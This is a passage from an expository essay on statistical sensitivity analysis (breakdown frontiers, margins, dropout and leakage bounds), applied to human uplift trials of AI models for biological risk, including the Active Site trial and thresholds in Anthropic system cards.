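- At least 10% benefit. If abduction was random, rank invariance can fail for everybody, even after an allowance for sampling error. With c as high as 0.06 it can still fail for about 70% of people.
- At least 25% benefit. Rank invariance can fail for about 70% if abduction was random, and c can reach about 0.10 if rank invariance holds for all.
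- At least 50% benefit. After the allowance for sampling error, rank invariance can fail for about 25% if abduction was random. At c = 0.03 it has to hold for everyone.

Since 0.03 is below both benchmarks, the data do not firmly support the claim that most people benefit, even though the 67% estimate seems to. The slope of each frontier also shows the trade-off between the assumptions. Between the two benchmark values of c, each extra percentage point of confounding lowers the largest r at which the claim still holds by about three points for the 10% claim and nearly eight for the 25% claim.

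The survey in this example covered 1,216 males but had wages for only 504, and Masten and Poirier dropped 56 of those because they had earned nothing. If abduction affected who found paid work, comparing only earners could be misleading. Neither c nor r measures this problem, and a breakdown frontier covers only the problems that its axes measure.

### A confidence band for the frontier

Researchers estimate the frontier from a sample, so the estimate has sampling error. Masten and Poirier draw a second curve beneath it, the lower confidence band. In about 95% of repeated samples, every combination below a 95% band lies in the true robust region. They draw only a lower band because an estimate that is too high would overstate the range of assumptions under which the conclusion holds.

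In the invented study, the estimated breakdown point for the claim that the model helps is 0.10. With 100 students in each group, its lower 95% confidence limit is practically zero, because sampling error alone could nearly explain the gap between the groups. With 10,000 in each group, the limit is about 0.09. A larger sample would bring the limit closer to 0.10 but not above it.

If a researcher calculated a separate 95% limit for the curve at each value of c, the chance that at least one of them was too high would exceed 5%. Readers may look at any combination, so the band has to hold at all of them together. In the *Supplement to "Inference on breakdown frontiers"* (2020), Masten and Poirier also interpret the band as meaning that, at each combination beneath it, a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the true value falls short of the claim.

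They calculate the band by repeatedly resampling the data and measuring how much the frontier moves. The standard bootstrap fails here because the frontier's formula has kinks, so they use a modified version. It depends on a tuning number, for which they offer only a rule of thumb. In the Ugandan data, the bands for the 10% and 25% claims moved substantially as that number changed. If abduction was random, the share of people for whom rank invariance could fail without overturning the 10% claim dropped from 100% to about 61% at the least favourable setting.

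### Where the idea came from

This kind of reasoning predates the term "breakdown frontier". In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association, which they thought implausible. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) puts the figure at five after allowing for sampling error in a large later study. Researchers have since found gene variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer, but their effect on cancer, an odds ratio of about 1.7, is far too weak to explain the association.

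A large breakdown value doesn't guarantee that a finding is right. Zhang and Small also describe a 1976 report, co-written by the chemist Linus Pauling, in which cancer patients on vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than similar patients. Hidden differences between the groups would have had to account for 100 of those days to bring the finding within sampling error. But doctors had apparently judged the treated patients terminally ill much earlier than the comparison patients, and randomised trials later found no benefit.

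Manski and Horowitz (1995) formally defined the breakdown point in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They supposed that some unknown fraction of the records came from the wrong population. According to Masten and Poirier's history of the idea, the breakdown point was the largest fraction of bad records at which the data still narrowed the answer at all. Jörg Stoye later extended the definition to any claim about the quantity of interest.

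Guido Imbens added a second dimension in 2003 by plotting how two features of a hidden confounder would together change an estimated effect. Each pair of values gave a single estimate instead of a range, and the estimate did not always move in one direction as the confounder grew stronger. His curves therefore did not always divide the plot cleanly into safe and unsafe regions.

Kline and Santos (2013) brought sampling error into the analysis in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions* by putting a confidence interval around the breakdown point. They studied missing wages in US census data and measured the violation by the largest gap between the distributions of missing and observed wages. They found that the well-known rise in the returns to schooling between 1980 and 1990 was fairly robust, except among the lowest earners, but that conclusions about changes in the 1990s were very sensitive.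 Masten and Poirier extended this kind of inference from a point to a frontier.

### Rosenbaum's bounds and the E-value

Two other measures of robustness to confounding are in wide use. Paul Rosenbaum's compares any two people, i and j, who have the same recorded traits. If πᵢ and πⱼ are their chances of getting the treatment, he assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [πᵢ/(1 − πᵢ)] / [πⱼ/(1 − πⱼ)] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means that both students had the same chance of choosing the model, as in a lottery. Γ = 2 allows one a 67% chance when the other has a 50% chance. The researcher raises Γ until the worst-case P value is no longer significant, and reports that Γ. Rosenbaum's original method tests the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect on anybody, whereas c-dependence bounds the size of the average effect.

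The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, needs only a risk ratio, RR, above 1:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the invented study, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the E-value is 2.37. If a hidden trait were equally associated with choosing the model and with succeeding, it would need a risk ratio of at least 2.37 with each to explain the result away. The E-value is convenient to report, but it is only one point on a frontier and leaves out the trade-off between the two associations. For example, a trait four times as common among the model's users could also explain the result away if it multiplied the chance of success by only 1.8.

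### What changes when the study is a randomised trial

Γ, the E-value and c all measure confounding. Random assignment rules out confounding, so c is zero by design in a properly run trial. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Zhang, 2020) says that a truly randomised experiment does not need a check for sensitivity to confounding.

They still apply it, as an illustration, to a US job-training programme. The breakdown point for the claim that the programme did not lower average earnings was 0.082 in the trial, and 0.037 when they replaced the trial's control group with men from a national survey. The survey comparison was less than half as robust even though its estimated gain was twice as large ($3,337 compared with $1,633). But the trial's 0.082 matters only if the randomisation went wrong, for example because staff moved people between arms. Quoting such a figure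 for an uplift trial would draw attention to a problem that randomisation had already solved.

With c fixed at zero, the frontier for the invented students shrinks to the first row of its table: rank invariance can fail for up to half of them. For the average effect nothing is left to plot, because rank invariance never mattered to it. Applied unchanged to an uplift trial, Masten and Poirier's pair of axes would make the average effect look immune to everything except sampling error. It isn't, since participants drop out, people in the control arm open chatbots, scorers make mistakes, and volunteers differ from attackers. Those are the assumptions that need axes. (Confounding returns if the researcher adds usage logs, because those people chose the model for themselves.)

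The six steps work with any axes for which someone can calculate bounds. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) uses them for studies that compare two groups before and after a policy. One axis measures how differently the groups would have changed without the policy, and the other measures how much people reacted before it began. *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (2026) keeps c and pairs it with the share of "defiers", people who do the opposite of what they were assigned to do.

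Masten and Poirier's general method for building an axis is to let a strong assumption hold for some people and a weak one for the rest, and to use the share of people in the second group as the parameter. They did this with rank invariance, and the method suits several problems in uplift trials. The parameter could be the share of control participants who secretly used a model, or the share of results that scorers got wrong. Both are easier to picture than c, and a trial can collect some evidence about them, as Active Site's did on AI use in the internet arm.

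The gap between volunteers and a target population is harder to measure because it depends on unrecorded traits. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) applies the same general kind of bounds to this gap. In its simulations, an unrecorded trait changed the treatment's effect and was distributed differently in the trial and the target population. When the assumed limit on the trait's influence was too low, the bounds missed the true effect every time. They became valid once the limit exceeded the trait's real influence.

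An uplift trial may need four or five axes, and a frontier with that many dimensions is hard to read. In their supplement, Masten and Poirier suggest several ways to summarize it. A researcher can report the size of the robust region, which allows a rough comparison between studies but hides the trade-offs between assumptions. Another option is to fix the proportions in which the assumptions fail, say two points of dropout for every point of leakage, and report how far they can fail together before the finding no longer holds. This gives a single breakdown point, which depends on the proportions chosen.

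## What would count as overturning a finding of uplift, or of no uplift?

Before drawing a breakdown frontier, a researcher has to state the conclusion exactly. "The model helps" becomes "the risk ratio is above 1", or above 2 if only a doubling would matter. "The model does not help" is harder to state exactly. No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, because every interval estimate has some width. The claim has to be that the effect is smaller than some amount, which somebody has to choose.

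### Why a null result is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the model had no effect. Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759 for the main outcome of the Active Site trial, which had four successes with models and five without. This result gives no reason to believe in uplift, but it also gives little reason to disbelieve in it, because a trial with so few successes would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

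Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a smaller trial with the same problem. In this 2024 pilot, eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which left the model little room to help. The company concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

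Medical researchers deal with this by setting a margin. An equivalence trial tests whether two treatments differ by less than the margin in either direction. A non-inferiority trial is one-sided and tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by no more than the margin. A safety claim about an AI model is also one-sided, since a model that hinders an attacker is not a concern. For a margin of m, the researcher tests the hypothesis that the risk ratio is m or more, and rejects it if the whole interval lies below m.

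Testing against a margin reverses the burden of proof. A small trial analyzed with an ordinary test tends to end in "no significant uplift", which is easy to misread as good news. When the same trial is tested against a margin, it usually establishes nothing because its interval is wide.

The direction in which an assumption fails also matters. If people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot, a helpful model looks less helpful than it is. That would not overturn a finding of uplift, but it could explain a finding of no uplift.

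Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. The standard is mainly for automated tests, but the same practice suits trials with people. Active Site ran a superiority trial, which it designed to detect uplift rather than to rule it out. Anyone who applies a margin to that trial now is choosing the margin after seeing the results.

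### The Active Site result against four margins

The trial's risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If every assumption holds, the data therefore rule out threefold or greater uplift but not twofold uplift, even though the estimate is below 1. Some researchers use a 90% interval here, which allows a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the effect small. The upper limit of that interval would be about 2.2, so the data still wouldn't rule out twofold uplift.

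Suppose the trial counted some people in the model arm as failures when they should have counted as successes. If the internet arm still has five successes, how many such errors would it take to overturn each conclusion?

| Conclusion | Extra successes needed, using the estimate alone | Extra successes needed, using the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No uplift at all | 2 | 0 (already fails) |
| Less than twofold | 7 | 0 (already fails) |
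| Less than threefold | 12 | 1 |
| Less than fivefold | 22 | 6 |

The twofold claim has no robust region, because sampling error is enough to overturn it even if every assumption holds. A researcher who drew the frontier from the estimate alone would wrongly report that the claim could withstand six such errors among 77 people. The threefold claim is nearly as fragile, because the interval would end at about 3.1 if each arm had five successes.

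Of the four claims, only the fivefold one leaves much room for violated assumptions, and that is reassuring only if a fourfold increase would be tolerable. The team's pooled analyses don't support the twofold claim either, because their upper limits are also above 2.

A trial would have to be much larger than Active Site's to rule out a doubling. If the model made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded in each arm, researchers would need roughly 600 people per arm, about eight times as many as Active Site had, for a 90% chance of an interval that ended below 2. They might need fewer people if they chose a task that more people can finish, since the width of the interval depends mostly on the number of successes.

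### A finding of uplift with room to spare

For a claim of uplift, the relevant limit is the lower end of the interval, which was 2.63 in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues. Violations of the trial's assumptions would together have to inflate the result by a factor of 2.63 before the data no longer supported the conclusion that the model helps. The estimate alone would suggest a factor of 4.16, so allowing for sampling error reduces the margin here too, but it remains substantial.

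Less bias is needed to overturn stronger claims. A claim of at least twofold uplift would fail if bias had inflated the result by a factor of about 1.3. A claim of at least threefold uplift fails even without bias, although the estimate is above 4.

These figures are odds ratios. If novices without models get exactly 5% of answers right, the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps Active Site's interval. Without this conversion the two trials seem to exclude each other, because Active Site's interval ends at 2.62 and Zhang and colleagues' begins at 2.63.

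The two findings are also vulnerable to different biases. Only a bias in the model's favour that more than doubled the odds of a right answer would overturn Zhang and colleagues' finding. People who knew they had AI may have tried harder, and Zhang and colleagues list such expectations as a possible bias because no placebo for a language model exists. But effort alone seems unlikely to have that large an effect when people with no training in biology answer specialist questions.

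### Thresholds that a developer has stated

Few developers have published trials that a threshold could apply to. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists such a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, give numbers.

The clearest thresholds are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In its threat analysis, Anthropic concluded that uplift of 5 times or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable.

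The control group scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. The card gives the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, both below 2.8. Anthropic judged Opus 4's result close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, its stricter protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

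A margin test supports that judgement. The card reports the scores as 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for Opus 4. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, well past 2.8. If they are already 95% intervals for the averages, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. "At most 2.8 times" fails on either reading. Sonnet 4's upper limit would be about 2.5 on the first reading and 3.0 on the second, so the case for clearing it depends on what the ± signs mean. (Anthropic had other evidence on Sonnet 4, including expert testing.)

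The upper threshold has a different defect, which is that no model could have reached 5 times the control group's score. When the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score in the other group gives a ratio of only 4. If "raw uplift" means a gain in score, the alternative criterion was also unreachable, because the largest possible gain was 0.75. A conclusion is not robust in any useful sense if no result could have overturned it.

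Anthropic changed the task and the measure for later models:

| Model and date | People and task | Stated threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Contractors plan the acquisition of a weapon | 2.8 times (acceptable), 5 times (significant risk) | 2.53 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | PhD-level experts write a protocol for making a virus | Above 2 times, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | 1.97 times, 5.8 failures |
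| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists write a protocol for making a virus | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 failures |

Anthropic registered the Opus 4.5 thresholds in advance, and the resulting ratio of 1.97 fell just below the first threshold of 2. People with the model scored 0.668 on average, which implies about 0.339 for the control group. Another 0.01 on the model group's average would have brought the ratio to 2. Marking errors of that size are easy to imagine, and sampling error adds further uncertainty. According to the card, the thresholds are highly conservative because even a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

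The control group also had four days to work, and it scored higher than the previous trial's control group, which had two days and scored about 0.27. Compared with that earlier group, the Opus 4.5 group's score of 0.668 would have been an uplift of 2.4 times. That comparison would be unfair because the Opus 4.5 group had the extra time too, but it shows that whether a result passes a ratio threshold depends partly on how well the control group does.

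For Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted only the critical failures of the people who had the model, and lowered the threshold from 4.5 to 1.8. The result of 4.3 was too high for the new threshold but would have met the old one. The company had warned in November that it might revise the threshold as it learned more, and a protocol with four critical failures does not work. The revision did not determine the safeguards either, since Anthropic applied strong ones anyway. But the statement that the model did not reach the threshold was true in April 2026 only because of the change. The new measure also no longer measures uplift, because it records how well people do with the model without subtracting how well they would have done without it, so random assignment no longer protects it.

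Ratings have since become more prominent. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a trial in which experts graded the results of seven PhD chemists who had the model and three who had only the internet. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reports that biology experts who worked with the model rated its uplift at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. An expert who rates uplift has to imagine how the work would have gone without the model, which is what a control arm is meant to estimate, and there is no obvious way to work out how wrong the rating could be.

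### Scores, ratios and differences

All these ratios compare scores, not chances of success. In the Opus 4 trial, every participant's plan contained critical failures. If one such failure is enough to make a plan fail, the success rate was zero in both groups and the risk ratio is undefined. The same plans therefore support both "2.53 times the score" and "no successes with or without the model". Researchers have to specify which of these the conclusion is about before they draw a frontier.

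The choice between a ratio and a difference matters just as much when success is rare. Expected harm depends on the number of extra successes, which is

number of attempts × unaided success rate × (risk ratio − 1)

With 100 attempts and an unaided success rate of 1%, a threefold increase adds two successes. With an unaided rate of 0.01%, the same increase adds 0.02, or one extra success for every 5,000 attempts. A ratio threshold treats the two cases alike. A difference threshold of, for example, five percentage points would count neither as uplift, although two extra successful attacks with a dangerous virus could be catastrophic. Both kinds of threshold require an estimate of how often people would try and how often they would succeed unaided.

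Active Site's main result supports different conclusions depending on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval, suited to small counts, of about −10 to 7. That interval rules out an increase of ten points or more, but the same data, with nine successes in total, do not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

The gap widens when someone applies the result to people with a lower success rate than the volunteers. Suppose that one attacker in 1,000 would succeed unaided. At the trial's upper limits, that rises to 2.6 in 1,000 if the ratio of 2.62 carries over, but to 71 in 1,000 if the difference of seven points does. Researchers often assume that ratios vary less across groups than differences do, and here that assumption gives the more believable answer, but the trial doesn't test it. The ratio can be much larger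 for less skilled people if the model gets them past a step that more skilled people manage alone.

A decision-maker can state the conclusion on both scales and ask for a frontier for each. Anthropic tried something like this with its first pair of criteria, five times or 0.8, but they would have worked better with numbers that a participant could reach.

### Two errors with unequal costs

For any threshold there are two claims to test, "uplift is above it" and "uplift is below it", and each has its own robust region. Under combinations of assumptions outside both regions, the data support neither claim. With a threshold of twofold, Active Site's main result supports neither claim even before any assumption is relaxed. With a threshold of fivefold, "uplift is below it" holds until the sixth extra success. When the data support neither claim, somebody still has to decide what to do, and that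 decision depends on which mistake would be worse.

Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could cause mass casualties. Restricting a harmless one deprives biologists of a useful tool and loses the developer customers. Suppose that safeguards cause a loss K whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent a harm H if it is. They are worth having if the probability of danger is greater than K/H. That threshold is 1% when the harm is 100 times the loss, and 50% when it is only twice the loss.

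Two people can therefore agree about everything in a frontier and still act differently. Suppose a company and a regulator both learn that one misjudged result would overturn the finding that uplift is less than threefold, and both put the chance of a threefold effect at 10%. The company already has a filter for dangerous biology questions and can switch it on cheaply. The regulator can only ban the model for everybody, which would greatly harm medicine and research. If the company acts at a 1% chance and the regulator at 50%, the company should use the filter and the regulator should allow the release.

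How much assumption violation a finding should withstand also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. A company that serves a model from its own computers can tighten safeguards when new evidence arrives. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, often cannot take them back, as McCaslin and colleagues point out. Such a developer has more reason to demand that a finding of "below the threshold" hold even under large violations of the trial's assumptions.

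Anthropic's decisions follow the cautious pattern. It put ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was safe without them, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that the existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still considers the precaution largely justified because the tests make the risk plausible. Anthropic went further with Mythos 5.1, restricting access to some biology capabilities even though it judged that the model could not replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need for a novel weapon.

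Caution does less harm if a developer can restrict some users and not others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The evidence about what the model can do is the same for both groups, but a user at a vetted hospital laboratory is much less likely to be an attacker than a member of the general public, and the laboratory has more to lose from a blocked answer.

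## How far could dropout, leakage and scoring errors move a trial's result?

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial's main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". If "large" means a doubling, sampling error alone undermines that conclusion, and the trial's interval also assumes that the trial ran as designed. But 25 people left or missed too many sessions, a few control participants used AI, new models came out partway through, and scorers may have made mistakes. Each of these could have moved the estimate, and the published counts let us work out roughly how far.

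### People who leave

Hong and colleagues required participants to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In the model arm, 13 of 77 people fell short, including two who left within 48 hours without ever using a model. In the internet arm, 12 of 76 fell short. I call all of these people leavers, though some kept coming and missed too many sessions. In the main analysis, Hong and colleagues credited leavers with anything they had achieved and counted the rest as failure.

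Counting people who quit as failures is correct if the question is how many people complete the work when given access to a model. It may be wrong if the question is how many would have completed it had they all kept going for eight weeks. The second question also matters for misuse, because a determined attacker would presumably keep going.

When estimating the effect under full attendance, any outcome a participant had not achieved before dropping out is missing data. Worst-case bounds fill in these outcomes with the most extreme possible values. The lower bound on the effect comes from counting every missing outcome as a failure in the model arm and a success in the internet arm, and the upper bound comes from doing the reverse.

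| Outcome | Leavers' missing results | With models | Internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | As reported | 53/77 (68.8%) | 42/76 (55.3%) | +13.6 points |
| Growing cells | Lowest effect | 53/77 (68.8%) | 52/76 (68.4%) | +0.4 |
| Growing cells | Highest effect | 64/77 (83.1%) | 42/76 (55.3%) | +27.9 |
| All three central tasks | As reported | 4/77 (5.2%) | 5/76 (6.6%) | −1.4 |
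| All three central tasks | Lowest effect | 4/77 (5.2%) | 17/76 (22.4%) | −17.2 |
| All three central tasks | Highest effect | 17/77 (22.1%) | 5/76 (6.6%) | +15.5 |

Two of the people who dropped out of each arm had already succeeded at growing cells, so only 11 and 10 results are missing for that task. The estimate stays barely positive however those 21 people would have done. But these bounds ignore sampling error, and the ordinary interval for growing cells already included zero. An interval that allowed for both missing results and sampling error would run from about −14 to 42 points.

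No leaver completed all three central tasks, so all 25 of their results are missing for the main outcome, and the bounds allow an effect in either direction. If seven of the 13 leavers in the model arm would have finished all three tasks, and none of the 12 in the internet arm, the risk ratio would be 2.2. This scenario is hard to believe because only 4 of the 64 people who stayed in the model arm (6%) finished, and the leavers' success rate would have to be more than eight times as high.

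### Assumptions between the best case and the worst

In a supporting analysis, Hong and colleagues compare only the people who stayed in the trial, and the models look more helpful. For growing cells, 51 of 64 succeeded with a model and 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant gap of 17 points (P = 0.025). But randomisation balanced the groups only at entry. Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, warn that people who stick with one treatment may not be comparable with those who stick with another, often for reasons nobody measured.

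*Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect* (2026) describes a popular compromise, which assumes that the treatment affects staying in the trial in only one direction. Having a model might, for example, keep some people in but never drive anyone out. To bound the effect among people who would have stayed whichever arm they were assigned to, the researcher trims the arm that kept the larger share until the shares match, once by removing its best results and once by removing its worst. Active Site's arms kept 83.1% and 84.2% of their members, so the researcher would trim less than one person. The bounds for growing cells are 16.4 to 17.7 points.

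Nearly all of that precision comes from the assumption. A model could keep some novices in the trial by helping them start, and lead others to quit by repeatedly giving them wrong advice. If it did each to equal numbers of novices, the dropout rates in the two arms would match even though different kinds of people had left.

Dropout is sometimes uneven across groups. In one of the experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people quit after being assigned a debunking conversation with an AI, compared with three assigned an irrelevant conversation and none assigned a list of information. The main analysis gave each person who quit their earlier score, which amounts to assuming that the debunking had no effect on them. The researchers also reported trimming bounds because nobody can check that assumption.

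*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much people who drop out can differ from those who stay. One parameter is the share of missing results that are informative, meaning that they are missing for reasons connected with the outcome. Another, τ, is the largest factor by which the success rate among people with informative missing results may exceed or fall short of the rate among people with results. In the paper's illustration, about 21% of outcomes are missing and the true effect is 17 points. The worst-case bounds run from −7 to 35. Setting τ to 3 narrows them to between 4 and 29, and also assuming that at most 80% of the missing results are informative narrows them to between 6 and 26.

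The same calculation narrows the bounds on the effect for Active Site's main outcome. If every leaver's absence was informative and τ is 3, the leavers' success rate could be anything from 2% to 19% in the model arm and from 3% to 23% in the internet arm. The bounds then shrink from between −17.2 and 15.5 points to between −4.7 and 1.4 points. The estimated risk ratio does not reach 2 until τ is about 7.8, so, ignoring sampling error, that is the breakdown point for dropout if the claim is "less than twofold".

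Ober-Reynolds (2026), in *Robustness to missing data*, defines a breakdown point that works for almost any outcome or statistical model. It measures selection by the squared Hellinger distance between people with complete results and people without. If the outcome is success or failure, with success rates p among stayers and q among leavers, the distance is

H² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q))

The distance is 0 when the two rates are equal and 1 when one group always succeeds and the other never does. It also measures how well someone who knew the outcomes could predict who leaves. In Active Site's model arm, a success rate of 6% among stayers and 54% among leavers (the seven out of 13 above) gives a distance of 0.16.

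Ober-Reynolds applies the method to three trials in developing countries. One offered Nigerian girls scholarships for middle school. The finding that fewer of them married has an estimated breakdown point of 0.17, with a lower confidence limit of 0.06. The finding that fewer left school has an infinite breakdown point, because the fall was 21 percentage points and only about a tenth of the results were missing, so no pattern of dropout could reverse it. (The same is true of Active Site's estimate for growing cells, if sampling error is ignored.) A programme for young women in Uganda raised wage employment by about one percentage point, with nearly a fifth of the results missing, and the breakdown point is only 0.03. People with and without results already differed by that much in their recorded characteristics, so it would not take much to overturn the finding.

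### Control participants who use a model

Suppose that a share λ of the control arm secretly uses the model, and that these people are typical and benefit as much as anyone else. If R is the true risk ratio, then

measured difference = (1 − λ) × true difference

measured ratio = R / (1 + λ(R − 1))

In Active Site's exit survey, 65 of the 76 people in the internet arm said they had never used AI, two said they had used it once, two said they had used it in up to a quarter of sessions, and seven gave no answer. If only the four who reported using AI did so, a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.90. If the seven who gave no answer also used it, the ratio would appear as 1.75. Both figures overstate the problem because they treat occasional use as full access, but people who broke the rule had a reason to deny it, so the survey may also have missed some users.

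Dilution like this moves a ratio towards 1 but never past it, so it can't have turned real uplift into the trial's measured 0.79. It matters more for the upper end of the interval. Dodd and colleagues note that the standard analysis, which compares people by assigned arm, is too lenient for claims that two treatments are equivalent, because leakage makes the arms look alike. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* adds that leakage that differs between the arms can exaggerate an effect as well as shrink it.

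The formulas also assume that people who depart from their assigned treatment are typical, which they often aren't. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin A in Indonesian villages, where a fifth of the children assigned to the vitamin never received it. Comparing the arms as assigned gave a 40% reduction in deaths, while the estimated reduction among children the supply could reach was over 70%. If the children who missed out had been typical, a 70% reduction would have shrunk to about 56%. It shrank to 40% because those children were already at higher risk of dying.

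In a trial with very few successes, untypical rule-breakers could greatly change the result. Five people in Active Site's internet arm completed all three tasks. If the four who admitted using AI were among those five, and would have failed without it, the true unaided rate would be 1 in 76 and the risk ratio 3.9. Hong and colleagues report that excluding the four changed none of their conclusions, but this does little to rule out that extreme case, because the remaining comparison would then be 4 of 77 against 1 of 72, which is not statistically significant. The extreme case is very unlikely, though, since two of the four used AI only once.

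A trial can correct for leakage if it records the outcomes of participants who didn't follow their assignment. The formula in *Poisson regression with adjustment for contamination and non-compliance in cohort studies* requires a count of those outcomes and assumes that the treatment works equally well for everyone who gets it.

Disappointment with the assigned group can cause both dropout and leakage. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of honey dressings for wounds in which everyone knew which dressing each patient was getting. Some patients assigned to ordinary dressings left in disappointment, and others switched to honey. Someone who joins an AI study hoping to use AI, but is assigned to use only a search engine, might likewise drop out or use AI anyway.

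### Models that change partway through

Paskov and colleagues use the term "intervention fidelity" for whether the treatment people received matches the one the researchers specified. Active Site specified its treatment loosely, as any model from three developers. GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

Everyone in the model arm got the newer models at the same time, so the comparison between the arms is still fair, but that fairness doesn't extend to claims about a particular model. About half of the model arm had already succeeded at growing cells before GPT-5 came out, so that result mostly reflects the models available in June 2025. The claim that GPT-5 provides less than twofold uplift has essentially no robust region, because the trial has no data on how people would have done with GPT-5 from the start.

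Some experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed that developers keep fixed versions of models available to researchers. This would make the treatment well defined, but a trial that takes eight weeks to run and months to publish would then describe a model that most people had stopped using.

### Mistakes in scoring

Two couriers collected Active Site's samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them, so that scorers could not favour either arm. But scoring errors that are equally common in both arms can still distort the result. If the true success rates were 10% with a model and 5% without, and scorers wrongly passed 3% of failures in both arms, the measured rates would be 12.7% and 7.9%, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6. If scorers instead missed a fifth of real successes in both arms, the ratio would stay at 2. When success is rare, there are many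 failures for scorers to pass by mistake, so false passes distort the ratio more than missed successes do.

The trial's result can depend on the choice of pass mark. After the trial ended, the team lowered the mark for producing the harmless virus to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach the original. Nobody analyzing the trial yet knew who had been in which arm, so nobody could have picked the new mark to favour one. A different mark could still have changed how many people completed all three tasks. Only four did in one arm and five in the other, so a change of one or two would be large.

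*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) proposes a measure of how much of a dataset would have to be corrupted to move an estimate by a chosen amount. We can apply the idea to Active Site by counting misjudged participants. Scorers would have to have misjudged at least 11 of the 153, all in the model's favour, to erase the gap in growing cells. Four errors would be enough to bring the main outcome's ratio up to 2 if all were false passes among the internet arm's five completions. It would take seven if the errors were missed successes in the model arm. Removing one of the internet arm's five successes changes the ratio as much as adding one to the model arm, but each further removal has a larger effect because fewer successes are left.

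A scoring problem in the trial's DNA assembly task emerged later. Participants had to choose materials before doing any laboratory work, and the original coding had 56 people in the model arm requesting the correct ones. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most people failed at the hands-on stage. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, checked the coding against the participants' notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several options that happened to include the right ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt.

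Many participants failed because they made a mistake at a step that required no manual skill, where a better model could have corrected them. The success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), instead of 12 in 56 (21%). The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose well may also have been better at the hands-on work.

The re-reading doesn't change the comparison between the arms. Success at the task depended on tests of the finished product, not on what people had requested, so the counts are still 12 of 77 with models and 14 of 76 without. Because the re-reading covered only the model arm, it can't show whether people with models chose better or worse than people without. It does weaken the secondary evidence on one of the 22 steps on which Hong and colleagues compared progress. The figures for "Requested the correct materials" are unreliable until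 somebody checks the internet arm's notebooks too.

The re-reading also gives a reason to expect later models to help more. If all 56 had used a workable combination and 41% had succeeded, the model arm would have had about 23 successes, or 30%, compared with 18% in the internet arm. That is a guess about a better model, and it doesn't mean the trial underestimated the models it tested.

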